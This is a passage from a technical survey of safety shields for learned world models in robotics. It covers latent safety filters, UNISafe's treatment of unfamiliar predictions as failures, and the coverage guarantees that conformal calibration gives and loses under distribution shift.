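He and colleagues therefore proposed a shield introduction schedule, which leaves the shield off until the world model's errors, especially in predicting violations, are no longer falling quickly. In the grid world, the shield was off for the first ten episodes, then active in every third episode up to episode 20, every second episode up to episode 30, and every episode after that. The agent took about 11,000 of its first 15,000 steps without the shield.

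In a test of the schedule, five agents trained with it and five without it on the fixed grid. Over the first 100 episodes, the agents with the schedule consistently earned more reward, which suggests that early shielding interferes with learning. But if the published curves include the penalty for each override, the agents without the schedule would score lower partly because their shield was on more often.

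The comparison covers only reward, so it does not show how many extra violations the schedule caused. He et al. also do not report how many of the 1,262 training violations on the fixed grid happened while the shield was off. They do not report this count for the cliff-driving task either, where the shield stayed off for the first 60 episodes, 50 of which used random actions.

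## What happens when a shield treats unfamiliar predictions as unsafe?

A shield can respond to overconfidence by counting an unfamiliar prediction as a failure, just like a predicted collision. Seo and colleagues built this rule into UNISafe, which extends an earlier design, the latent safety filter. In their tests, UNISafe prevented many accidents that the earlier filter missed, but it overrode the robot much more often and left more tasks unfinished.

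### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) introduced latent safety filters in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. The filters adapt Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a control-theory method for finding the states from which a system can no longer avoid failure. All other states correspond to the winning region of a classical shield. The traditional method needs equations of motion, which the filters replace with a latent world model.

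A failure classifier learns from labelled recordings and gives each latent state $z$ a margin $\ell(z)$, which is negative for a failure and positive for a safe state. The filter then learns a safety value $V$ from the safety Bellman equation,

$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V(z)$ is the smallest margin the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as safely as possible. If the value is negative, no available action can prevent a failure, at least according to the model.

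Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so a good moment can make up for a bad one. Suppose one route past a loading dock has margins of 0.8, 0.6, −0.2 and 0.7, and another has a margin of 0.4 at all four steps. The first route has the higher total, 1.9 compared with 1.6, but the robot goes over the edge where the margin is negative. The safety Bellman equation scores each route by its lowest margin, −0.2 for the first and 0.4 for the second, so the second route scores higher.

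In practice, the filter learns from a discounted version,

$$V(z)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z)+\gamma\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

which makes repeated updates converge. With the value of $\gamma=0.9999$ that Seo and colleagues used, the extra term has little weight. Training takes place in imagined rollouts that start from recorded states. A backup policy learns alongside $V$ to choose the action with the highest safety value.

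At run time, the filter predicts the next state under the task policy's proposed action. If the value of that state is above a small threshold $\delta$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over. The filter does its long look-ahead during training, so unlike AMBS, it doesn't need to sample hundreds of rollouts before each action. Cao and Bansal measured about 18 milliseconds per step for a filter of this type on a fast graphics card.

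AMBS estimates the risk of leaving the task policy in control, whereas a latent safety filter estimates whether the backup policy could still prevent a failure. The filter can therefore let a reckless driver continue until the last moment when braking would still work. It rarely intervenes as a result, but a small error in $V$ can make it intervene too late.

### Making unfamiliarity a failure

$V$ is learned from imagined futures, so the world model's mistakes can make it wrong. For example, when the imagined Dubins car jumps out of the purple rectangle, the states before the jump receive a positive value. UNISafe corrects this by adding a measure of unfamiliarity, $u$, to the latent state. An ensemble predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and $u$ is the Jensen–Rényi divergence between its members' predictions.

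A state now counts as a failure if the classifier recognises a known hazard or if $u$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$, which comes from held-out recordings. The combined margin is

$$\tilde\ell(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\},$$

where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Take the earlier example, in which the divergence was 0.048 in the familiar corridor and 0.84 on the wet ramp. Let $\epsilon=0.5$ and $\kappa=1$, and suppose the classifier wrongly gives both places a margin of 0.8. The combined margin is 0.45 in the corridor and −0.34 on the ramp, so the filter treats driving onto the ramp as a failure even though the classifier sees no danger there.

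The factor $\kappa$ sets how bad an unfamiliar state is compared with a known hazard, which matters when the backup policy must choose between them. Changing $\kappa$ does not change which states count as failures, because the sign of $\kappa(\epsilon-u)$ depends only on whether $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$.

Since $u$ describes a transition, it can be high at the moment of the jump. The safety Bellman equation then carries that warning back to all the states that lead to the jump, and the warning remains even if later predictions look normal.

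### Planning ahead instead of raising an alarm

A simpler monitor that checks only the next step would raise an alarm when the robot is about to enter unfamiliar territory, but this may be too late. At its constant speed, the Dubins car in these experiments has a minimum turning radius of 80 centimetres, so if it heads straight for a boundary, it must start turning at least 80 centimetres away. The simpler monitor would raise the alarm about 5 centimetres away.

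UNISafe can intervene in time because $V$ is already negative wherever the car can no longer turn away, even if the next step is entirely familiar. Planning also gives the robot a backup policy that has learned which actions lead back to safe and familiar states, whereas an alarm only flags the current action as bad.

### Results on the Dubins car

The earlier comparison of density estimates and ensemble disagreement used a test in which the car had to stay within a band 1.2 metres wide. Seo and colleagues also let each filter's backup policy drive from safe starting states. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of safe states classified as safe and the share of unsafe states classified as unsafe.

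| Measure of unfamiliarity | Balanced accuracy | Runs that stayed safe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.94 | 97% |
| Variance of the members' means | 0.93 | 94% |
| Density of latent state and action | 0.92 | 77% |
| Maximum predicted variance | 0.83 | 79% |
| Density of latent state alone | 0.77 | 64% |

Seo and colleagues call the second measure "total uncertainty", but they compute it from networks that predict only a mean, so it does not include predicted noise. This measure did almost as well as the divergence, perhaps because the simulated car has little randomness that could be mistaken for ignorance.

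The density of state and action had nearly as high a balanced accuracy as the two best measures, yet the backup policy that used it left the band in almost a quarter of the runs. Balanced accuracy does not depend on where the car goes. A backup policy picks the actions with the highest predicted safety, so it may steer the car into the few places where that prediction is too optimistic.

The choice of threshold mattered more than the choice between the two best measures. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy from 0.94 to 0.71, because the filter then recognised only 43% of unsafe states. Lowering it by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy to 0.90, mainly because the filter rejected more safe states.

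In the test with a circular obstacle, Seo and colleagues also varied how many random trajectories they added to the 1,000 expert ones. Only the random trajectories could contain collisions.

| Random trajectories added | Balanced accuracy without $u$ | Balanced accuracy with $u$ |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
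| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Without any examples of failure, the ordinary latent safety filter did no better than guessing. Adding $u$ helped most when such examples were scarce and made no difference once there were 500 random trajectories. With 50 random trajectories, it raised the share of safe runs from 63% to 82% for 181 difficult starts in which the car faced the obstacle. Over all roughly 10,000 safe starts, the filters performed about equally, with 98% of runs safe without $u$ and 97% with it.

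This test also required an exception to the rule. A car that avoids the obstacle may leave the area the recordings cover, and the filter would then treat its escape as a failure. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the penalty outside that area, which a robot with only a camera could not do.

### Pulling a block from a stack

The next test used camera images from a simulated robot arm. The arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block came to rest on the bottom one. The filters learned from 3,000 trajectories of a DreamerV3 task policy, including some failures. Seo and colleagues then ran the task policy with each filter from 1,000 random starting positions.

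| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Steps overridden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without $u$ | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter trained only on successes | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| UNISafe with Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| UNISafe with data density | 66% | 24% | 10% | 28% |

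The drop in failures from 30% to 20% is the fairest measure of the uncertainty term's effect, and it is much too large to result from the choice of starting positions. Successes rose by only 4 percentage points, while unfinished trials rose by 7. UNISafe also overrode about five times as many steps.

In *UNISafe* (2025), the version using the variance of means failed in 18% of trials, two points less than the version using the Jensen–Rényi divergence, although the paper and its project page claim the lowest failure rate for the divergence. With 1,000 trials each, that difference could easily be chance, but the difference in unfinished trials could not. The divergence gave the best combination of safety and success.

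In further tests, they added a second task policy that imitated 200 safe demonstrations, and a harder version of the task with blocks of varying size, weight and friction. Across the four combinations of policy and difficulty, failure rates ranged from 41% to 58% without a filter and from 15% to 31% with UNISafe. With the imitation policy, the ordinary latent safety filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51% on the normal task and from 58% to 62% on the harder one.

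### Jenga with a real robot

Seo and colleagues also tested UNISafe on a real robot arm that pulls a block from a Jenga tower and places it on top. The training data was 480 successful trajectories, 90 failures and 150 random movements that never touched the tower. They then replayed the actions from 50 trajectories in which the tower had collapsed, with one of the two filters in place.

The tower fell in about 4 of the 50 replays (8%) with UNISafe and about 41 (82%) with the ordinary latent safety filter. UNISafe overrode 19% of actions and the ordinary filter overrode 8%, even though the ordinary filter's higher override threshold (0.2 compared with 0.05) should have made it intervene earlier.

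This is the strongest result for UNISafe, but every replay came from a trajectory that had ended in collapse, so the test cannot measure how often UNISafe would block a successful attempt. The block layout was also nearly the same each time, and Seo and colleagues say the filter cannot reliably protect a tower with an entirely different layout.

For such cases they propose a further rule that halts the robot if even the backup action leads to an unfamiliar prediction. In their demonstrations, the system kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training data. A stationary arm can usually stop safely and wait for help. The Dubins car cannot stop, so the rule would not work for it.

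### When caution makes the robot stall

Cao and Bansal tested UNISafe on another simulated task, in which an arm places a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They created errors in the world model by changing its time step or delaying its observations. UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter under these conditions, but it often left the task unfinished. It repeatedly classified the scene as unfamiliar and handed control to the backup policy until the arm stalled.

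They suggest that disagreement is more common here than for the Dubins car because the arm has more possible actions and complicated contacts with objects. The safety Bellman equation may add to the problem. Suppose the arm is already in an unfamiliar state with a margin of −0.1, and the only way back to familiar states leads through one with a margin of −0.2. The equation values a path by its lowest margin, so staying put forever has a value of −0.1 and returning has a value of −0.2, and the backup policy would learn to stay where it is.

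The same measure of disagreement stayed low in the slippery zone of their Dubins-car test, even though the dynamics had changed there. It can therefore give too many warnings in one task and too few in another. Adjusting the threshold $\epsilon$ cannot solve both problems at once, because raising it reduces both needed and unneeded warnings.

A third test used a real arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Cao and Bansal replayed 20 successful and 20 failed trajectories under each of three conditions with four filters, for 480 runs in total. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, because the movement was unfamiliar. It did much worse when the camera images were delayed. Cao and Bansal suggest that old images still look familiar, so the models in the ensemble continue to agree. In that condition, the best existing filter prevented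 only half as many failures as their own, which reacts to the measured gap between predicted and observed latent states. They were testing UNISafe as a competitor to their own filter, but their simulated results fit those of Seo and colleagues, who also found fewer failures and more unfinished trials.

### Safe actions that the latent state cannot distinguish

A shield would reject some safe actions even without a penalty for unfamiliarity. Mootz and colleagues measure how many safe actions a filter must reject because of the latent state it uses. They divide the recorded latent states and actions into cells of similar cases. The "overlap" is the share of safe cases whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

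A filter that makes one decision per cell and must accept no recorded unsafe case has to reject every cell that contains one, so it rejects at least the overlap. In the maze, the overlap was 96–97% for the world model's latent state and 44–46% for a separate encoder trained on safety labels. These figures depend on the size of the cells. Raising the number of latent clusters from 100 to 200 lowered the overlap to 84–86% for the latent state and 37% for the encoder.

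A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the actual filters rejected far fewer safe actions than this. But even with a reference filter that had access to the simulator's full state, the ball stopped short of 22% of the reachable goals without colliding, the same share as with the filter that used the separate encoder.

### Why failures remain

UNISafe still failed in 20% of the block-plucking trials, and Seo and colleagues do not break these failures down by cause. They acknowledge that the world model can be wrong even in familiar situations, where the ensemble gives no warning. Reinforcement learning also only approximates $V$ and the backup policy, so the filter may intervene too late or substitute a poor action.

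The method also handles randomness badly, because $V$ learns the average over possible next states. Suppose pulling the block leads to a value of 0.5 in 70% of cases and −0.3 in the other 30%. The average is 0.26, above the threshold of 0.1 used in this test, so the filter accepts an action with a 30% chance of failure. If the model has learned these odds correctly, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the divergence should stay low.

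*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) keeps UNISafe's uncertainty term and adds a second learned component to address this weakness. This component shifts the predicted distribution of next states, so the filter can account for plausible bad outcomes as well as the average one. The shift affects only the random part of the latent state, so it does not cover errors in the recurrent part. *Robust Visuomotor Policy Learning in Uncertain World Models* (Seo, 2026) also trains policies against imagined futures that are difficult but realistic.

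UNISafe can also miss errors in the world model that generates its imagined futures. It measures uncertainty by comparing the five networks in a separate ensemble (ten for the Dubins car) with each other, not with the world model. If the networks all correctly predict that the car will enter the purple rectangle while the world model predicts a jump to safety, $u$ is low and the jump goes undetected.

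Seo and colleagues used a separate ensemble partly to save computation and partly because an ensemble of full world models is hard to train. Each world model learns its latent representation and dynamics together, so the ensemble members would have to predict a target that keeps changing. On the Dubins car, an ensemble of transition models within the RSSM reached a balanced accuracy of 0.91, and 92.5% of its runs stayed safe, compared with 0.94 and 97% for the separate ensemble. These results support their choice on a simple task, but they acknowledge that a separate ensemble may not accurately reflect the world model's own uncertainty.

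### Density, evidence and discarded rollouts

A density-based constraint keeps the robot where training data is plentiful. Kang and colleagues introduced Lyapunov density models in 2022, which are meant to do this over time. Such a constraint needs no ensemble, but density measures how common a situation is, not how well the model predicts it. A rare stretch of dry floor may be easier to predict than a common contact between two blocks. Density is also hard to estimate in large latent spaces, and the latent state in the block-plucking task has 1,536 numbers. On that task, the density version of UNISafe failed more often than the version that uses the divergence and left slightly more trials unfinished.

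*Evidential Latent World Models for Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning* presents MUARL, which estimates both kinds of uncertainty with a single dynamics model. It uses evidential deep learning, in which a network predicts an outcome and the strength of the evidence for it. In the usual version for numerical predictions, the network outputs a noise variance $s^2$ and a number $\nu$, which acts like a count of relevant observations. The epistemic variance is $s^2/\nu$. With $s^2=0.04$, $\nu=10$ gives 0.004, as in the earlier corridor example, and $\nu=0.25$ gives 0.16, as on the wet ramp.

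MUARL adds these estimates to TD-MPC2, an agent that plans in a latent space. Its planner penalises both predicted safety costs and uncertainty, and automatically adjusts the weight of each penalty. On a car-navigation task, it detected unfamiliar situations markedly better than ensembles and normalizing flows, the type of density estimate that Seo and colleagues tested. It also had lower safety costs than the comparison methods on Safety Gymnasium navigation tasks. A single network takes less compute to run than an ensemble, but it has to learn when to predict a low $\nu$ without data from the situations where that prediction matters most. The predicted variance that Chua and colleagues examined has the same weakness.

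The rollout filter by Liu and colleagues uses disagreement only during training. It flags an imagined step if the disagreement is more than two standard deviations above the running average for that position in the rollout. It discards the rollout if it flags at least a quarter of the steps. Filtering alone improved on DreamerV3 in the driving simulator, and combining it with the reward for exploration worked better still.

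The algorithm discards a 15-step rollout only if at least four steps are unusual, so a rollout with a single impossible jump stays in the training data. The threshold also rises if disagreement increases in all rollouts. Nothing checks the policy's actions once it is in use.

Penalizing uncertainty during training may not be enough either. Seo and colleagues trained a block-plucking policy on recorded data and subtracted a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement from its reward. The policy still failed in 63% of trials, and in 95% on a harder version of the task. Adding UNISafe at run time reduced these rates to 26% and 36%. On the normal task, successes rose only from 36% to 41%, and a third of the trials now ended unfinished. On the harder version, successes rose from 5% to 41%.

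## What does conformal calibration of a shield guarantee?

UNISafe treats a prediction as a failure when ensemble disagreement exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. Seo and colleagues set that threshold by conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to find a value that the score will stay below on a chosen share of new examples. This guarantee holds for any score, even one from a poor model. But it assumes that new examples come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, and that assumption is most likely to fail where a shield is needed.

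### Split conformal prediction, step by step

The simplest version, split conformal prediction, sets aside $N$ examples that the model did not train on. Suppose engineers hold out 99 runs of the warehouse robot and give each run one disagreement score. They want a threshold that a new run will exceed at most 5% of the time, so $\alpha=0.05$. They sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest and pick the one at position

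$$\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil=\lceil 0.95\times100\rceil=95.$$

The 95th smallest score becomes the threshold. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 99 old runs and the new one is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. If there are no ties, the new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is below the threshold if it takes one of the first 95 places, which happens with probability exactly 95%.

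The method needs a minimum amount of data. With 18 runs, the formula sets the threshold at the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist, so no finite threshold gives 95% coverage.

The 95% is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. With 99 runs, the coverage of a particular threshold typically differs from 95% by about 2 percentage points. Seo and colleagues had only 30 calibration trajectories for the Jenga task and used $\alpha=0.1$, which makes the threshold the 28th smallest score. Even if every assumption holds, such a threshold has about a 4% chance of covering fewer than 80% of new trajectories.

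### From steps to trajectories

A shield checks individual steps, but calibrating on individual steps is a problem because steps from one trajectory are not exchangeable with steps from another. Steps within a trajectory share the same floor, load and lighting, and each state leads to the next. If every step in a trajectory had the same score, 99 of its steps would carry no more information than one.

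UNISafe therefore calibrates on whole trajectories, with two error levels. Within each calibration trajectory, it finds the value that all but a share $\alpha_{\text{trans}}$ of the steps stay below, and this value becomes the trajectory's score. It then applies the split conformal rule to these scores with error level $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$. If calibration and test trajectories are exchangeable, a new trajectory satisfies

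$$\Pr\left(\text{at least }1-\alpha_{\text{trans}}\text{ of its steps have }u\leq\epsilon\right)\geq1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

For block plucking, Seo and colleagues set both levels to 0.05 and used 100 calibration trajectories. In a familiar run of 60 steps, at most three steps should exceed the threshold, with probability at least 95%. The other 5% of runs may contain any number of false alarms, so the theorem allows false alarms on up to 9.75% of all familiar steps. For the Jenga task, where both levels were 0.1, it allows them on up to 19%.

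Setting $\alpha_{\text{trans}}=0$ would give a simpler guarantee, that 95% of familiar trajectories trigger no alarms. Each trajectory's score would then be its highest disagreement, which a single noisy step can inflate. Seo and colleagues found that this tends to set the threshold too high, so the filter accepts too many unfamiliar transitions.

### False alarms and missed dangers

UNISafe's guarantee limits false alarms on familiar trajectories, but not how often dangerous unfamiliar transitions score below the threshold, because the calibration data contain no such transitions. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee covers only in-distribution data and one component of the filter.

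Conformal calibration can work perfectly on a useless detector. Suppose a detector ignores the robot and gives every run a random score. After calibration, 95% of familiar runs stay below the threshold, as intended, but so do 95% of runs that end in a crash.

An ensemble can do worse than the random detector when its members make the same mistake. In the earlier example of a 15-degree ramp, five networks predicted slips of about 3 centimetres with a spread of 0.06, while the real slip was 40 centimetres. If ordinary driving gives a calibrated threshold of 0.2 centimetres, the shield accepts the ramp every time, and the guarantee still holds. Calibrating on 10,000 familiar runs instead of 99 would estimate the threshold more precisely but wouldn't change the decision.

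### Calibrating predicted chances of safety

Other methods calibrate a quantity closer to safety. Mao, Sobolewski and Ruchkin (2024), in *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, predict from recent camera images whether a system will be safe a set number of steps later. Some of their predictors forecast future images with a world model and then classify them, while others predict safety directly. They tested the predictors on a simulated racing car that must stay on the track and a simulated cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of vertical.

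The method first corrects the predicted probabilities using held-out data and sorts the predictions into bins of equal size. It then draws many random samples from each bin and records the gap between the average predicted chance of safety and the share of cases that were actually safe. Conformal prediction turns these gaps into a bound $c$ for the bin. If the samples are independent and come from a fixed set of controllers, the theorem guarantees that the gap for another sample drawn the same way is at most $c$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

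With $\alpha=0.05$, the average bound was 0.022 for the car and 0.0041 for the cart. In the plotted example, the bounds contained more than 95% of the errors on test data. The published algorithm appears to contain a mistake. It selects the $\lceil(M/2+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest of $M$ gaps. For $M=100$ that is the 49th, which would cover only about half of new samples, whereas the split conformal rule requires the 96th. The test results suggest that the experiments used the correct position.

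The bound applies to a bin's average, but a shield has to decide individual cases. A shield's predictions can match the average even if it lets every unsafe action through, as with the earlier shield that predicted a 1% risk for every state–action pair. Mao and colleagues leave interventions to later work, so their experiments don't measure the safety rate of a shielded system.

They also found that predictors based on a world model lost accuracy faster over long horizons than direct ones. An extended version, *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025), found the opposite with newer world models. It attributes miscalibrated risk estimates to forecast images drifting away from the training data as errors accumulate. To correct this, it adapts the safety classifier to the drifted images without new labels, by pushing it towards more decisive predictions. On two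 simulated tasks and a small physical car, the adapted classifier misclassified unsafe situations as safe substantially less often under such shifts. Without labels, though, the adaptation provides no check that more decisive predictions are also more accurate.

### Calibrating the model's error

In UNISafe, high coverage means few false alarms. But if the score measures the model's prediction error, high coverage means that few real outcomes fall outside the range the shield accounts for.

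*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* takes this approach in a method called LUCID. Its main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the latent state that the world model forecasts and the one it computes after receiving the real image. The calibrated threshold defines a set of plausible forecasts, and the learned component described earlier searches that set for the worst one. Another conformal threshold excludes latent states unlike the training data, so that the search does not return accidents that could not happen.

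LUCID uses the highest score in each trajectory. In tests with a simulated car, it used 1,000 calibration trajectories and $\alpha=0.01$, so the threshold was the 991st smallest score. The plausible set should then contain the real latent state at every step in at least 99% of familiar trajectories. When the car's steering command could reverse at random, LUCID failed in 3.8% of trials, compared with 11.4% for a filter that used the ordinary forecast. On a real robot arm, the reported failure rate fell from 44% to 13%.

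Coverage of the real outcome does not ensure safety here, because the search for the worst forecast is approximate. The guarantee also applies to latent states, so it gives no protection if the encoder discards information about the hazard.

### Latent error bounds with robust planning

*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) combines calibrated error bounds with a planner in a method called SLS². The world model is a JEPA, as in *JEPA-Shield*. The method calibrates three quantities on held-out data: the model's one-step prediction error, the region of latent space that the data cover, and the threshold of a classifier that detects constraint violations.

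For the prediction error $e$, a network first estimates a covariance matrix $\Sigma(s,u)$ for each latent state $s$ and action $u$. This matrix gives the shape of an ellipsoid of likely errors, but its size may be wrong. Conformal prediction corrects the size by finding a single number $q$ for the set

$$\mathcal{E}(s,u)=\{e: e^\top\Sigma(s,u)^{-1}e\leq q\}.$$

To cover a plan of $T$ steps with total error probability $\delta$, the method calibrates each step at $\delta/T$. A 10-step plan with $\delta=0.05$ needs a level of 0.005 per step, which requires at least 199 calibration transitions for $q$ to be finite. The planner then propagates these ellipsoids along the planned path to form a tube around it, while a feedback controller corrects deviations. The whole tube must stay in the region covered by the data and satisfy the classifier.

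By the theorem, the real latent states stay inside the tube for all $T$ steps with probability at least $1-\delta$ under three assumptions. The errors during operation must be exchangeable with those in the calibration data, the ellipsoids computed along the planned path must be large enough for the states the robot actually reaches, and the controller must handle every disturbance within those ellipsoids. Nath and colleagues support the first assumption by collecting calibration data from varied starting states and goals. Dividing $\delta$ among the steps accounts for dependence among the errors in a new run, but not for dependence among calibration steps from the same run.

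Staying in the tube is safe only if the classifier is right. Nath and colleagues calibrate the classifier's threshold on images that violate the constraint, which limits how often it misses a violation. They can do this because the simulator produces labelled violations on request. The limit applies only to violations drawn from the same source as the calibration images. The planner searches for paths that the classifier accepts, so it may find the classifier's mistakes unusually often. The $\delta$ in the theorem does not include these mistakes.

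SLS² was tested on 35 random start and goal pairs in each of three simulated tasks. The table gives the share of runs that satisfied the constraint. The middle column shows results for SLS² with the classifier and the data region but without the tubes, and the last column shows results for the latent safety filter that UNISafe extends.

| Task and constraint | SLS² | Without tubes | Latent safety filter |
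|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reacher: keep a joint within a set range | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube: keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope: avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The difference between the first two columns on the cube and rope tasks is good evidence that planning for model error prevented violations. SLS² also reached the goal safely in 89% of rope trials and 94% of cube trials. But with only 35 trials, even a perfect record is compatible with a failure rate of about 8%. A hardware test with a real rope used the planner without its safety constraints, so it did not measure a safety rate.

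### How a shield changes its own data

All of these guarantees require the data during operation to resemble the calibration data, but a working shield changes the data. Suppose engineers calibrate on runs in which the robot cuts close to a shelf. The shield then forces it into wide turns across a part of the floor that those runs never covered. UNISafe's calibration trajectories came from the task policy without a filter, but in the block-plucking task UNISafe overrode about 38% of steps. Its backup policy also trains on imagined latent states, while the calibration scores come from states computed with real images.

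If the distributions of trajectories before and after deployment differ by a total variation distance of $d$, coverage is at least $1-\alpha-d$. A threshold calibrated for 95% coverage therefore covers at least 75% when $d=0.2$. For a shield that changes most trajectories, $d$ may be close to 1, which leaves no guarantee.

A change affects coverage only if it affects the score. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses this to argue that a calibrated safety region can remain valid under some changes in starting position or dynamics. It also suggests monitoring conformal p-values. For a disagreement score, the p-value is roughly the share of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. A long run of low p-values indicates a shift, but the p-values would look normal on the ramp where all members agree on a wrong prediction.

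*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) subtracts a conformal margin from the predicted safety value and switches to the backup policy when the result is too low. The paper acknowledges that this switching can differ from the switching during data collection, which would break exchangeability.

Exploration also changes the data, because a learning agent keeps updating its policy, and an agent like Plan2Explore deliberately seeks states where its models' predictions disagree strongly. Retraining the ensemble changes the scores too, so an old threshold no longer has its stated guarantee, even in a familiar corridor.

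### Recalibrating with the shield in place

The most direct response is to collect new calibration data while the shield is running. For calibration over whole episodes, *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), a study of adaptive cruise control, requires the filter, the episode length and the rules for starting and ending an episode to stay fixed. If engineers use the new threshold to change the filter, they change the distribution of episodes and have to calibrate again or find another bound. The study also distinguishes coverage from safety, which requires the action finally applied to satisfy the safety constraint even when the filter falls back on another controller.

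Repeated calibration may eventually settle on a stable safety margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a robot among other agents that react to it, such as drivers who move into the larger gap left by a cautious car. The paper looks for a margin that remains valid for the behaviour it causes.

Engineers can avoid this loop by freezing the shield and using new runs only to test it. If 59 independent runs contain no violation, they can be 95% confident that the violation rate under those conditions is below 5%. This bound doesn't apply to a later version of the agent, and collecting the runs exposes the robot to whatever the shield misses.

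### Weighting and wider margins

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, gives more weight to calibration examples that are more common in deployment than in calibration. *From Uncertain to Safe* (2025), on the control of physical systems with generative models, describes it as a response to covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between input and outcome does not. If 10% of calibration runs but 50% of deployed runs cross damp floors, each damp run gets a weight of 5 and each dry run about 0.56. If no calibration run visited a corridor, there are no runs to weight for it. In the slippery zone of the test by Cao and Bansal, the relation between input and outcome does change, because the same action has a different result there.

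*Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the input space into regions and allows for some shift within each one. *When Environments Shift* (2026) develops a method that is robust to changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms. With the simple bound above, a designer who knows that $d$ is at most 0.03 can keep 95% coverage by calibrating for 98%. With 99 runs, that means taking the 98th smallest score as the threshold instead of the 95th. If $d$ could be 0.05 or more, no finite threshold is certain to keep 95% coverage.

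Raising the threshold makes the planner in SLS² more cautious by widening the tube, but in UNISafe it lets the robot enter less familiar states. Restoring the promised coverage in UNISafe after a shift can therefore make the filter less safe.

### Adaptive conformal methods

Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, drops exchangeability and corrects itself as results arrive. Let $\text{err}_t$ be 1 if the real outcome at step $t$ fell outside the predicted range and 0 otherwise. The method updates its working error level by

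$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\alpha_t$ and widens the next range, while a correct prediction narrows it slightly. For any sequence of outcomes, the average error over $T$ steps differs from $\alpha$ by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1)+\eta}{\eta T}.$$

With $\alpha=\alpha_1=0.05$, $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the long-run error rate is within 1 percentage point of 5%.

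This average allows errors to cluster where they are most dangerous. If 400 of the 10,000 steps are on wet ramps, the range can be wrong on all of them and on 100 other steps, and the error rate is still exactly 5%. Also, 200 correct predictions in a smooth corridor raise $\alpha_t$ from 0.05 to 0.15, so the robot reaches the ramp with a narrower range. It then takes 11 consecutive errors to bring $\alpha_t$ back below 0.05, but a single error near an edge may be enough to cause a fall. The method also learns only from actions the robot takes, so when the shield overrides an action, the method gets no data on what that action would have done.

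*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) applies the idea to shields with a method called ACoFi, which adjusts the threshold for switching from a learned filter to its backup policy to account for the filter's prediction errors. ACoFi led to fewer unsafe actions than fixed thresholds did, without excessive switching. The backup is only the safest policy according to the learned safety values, so it can still choose a poor action after a well-timed switch.
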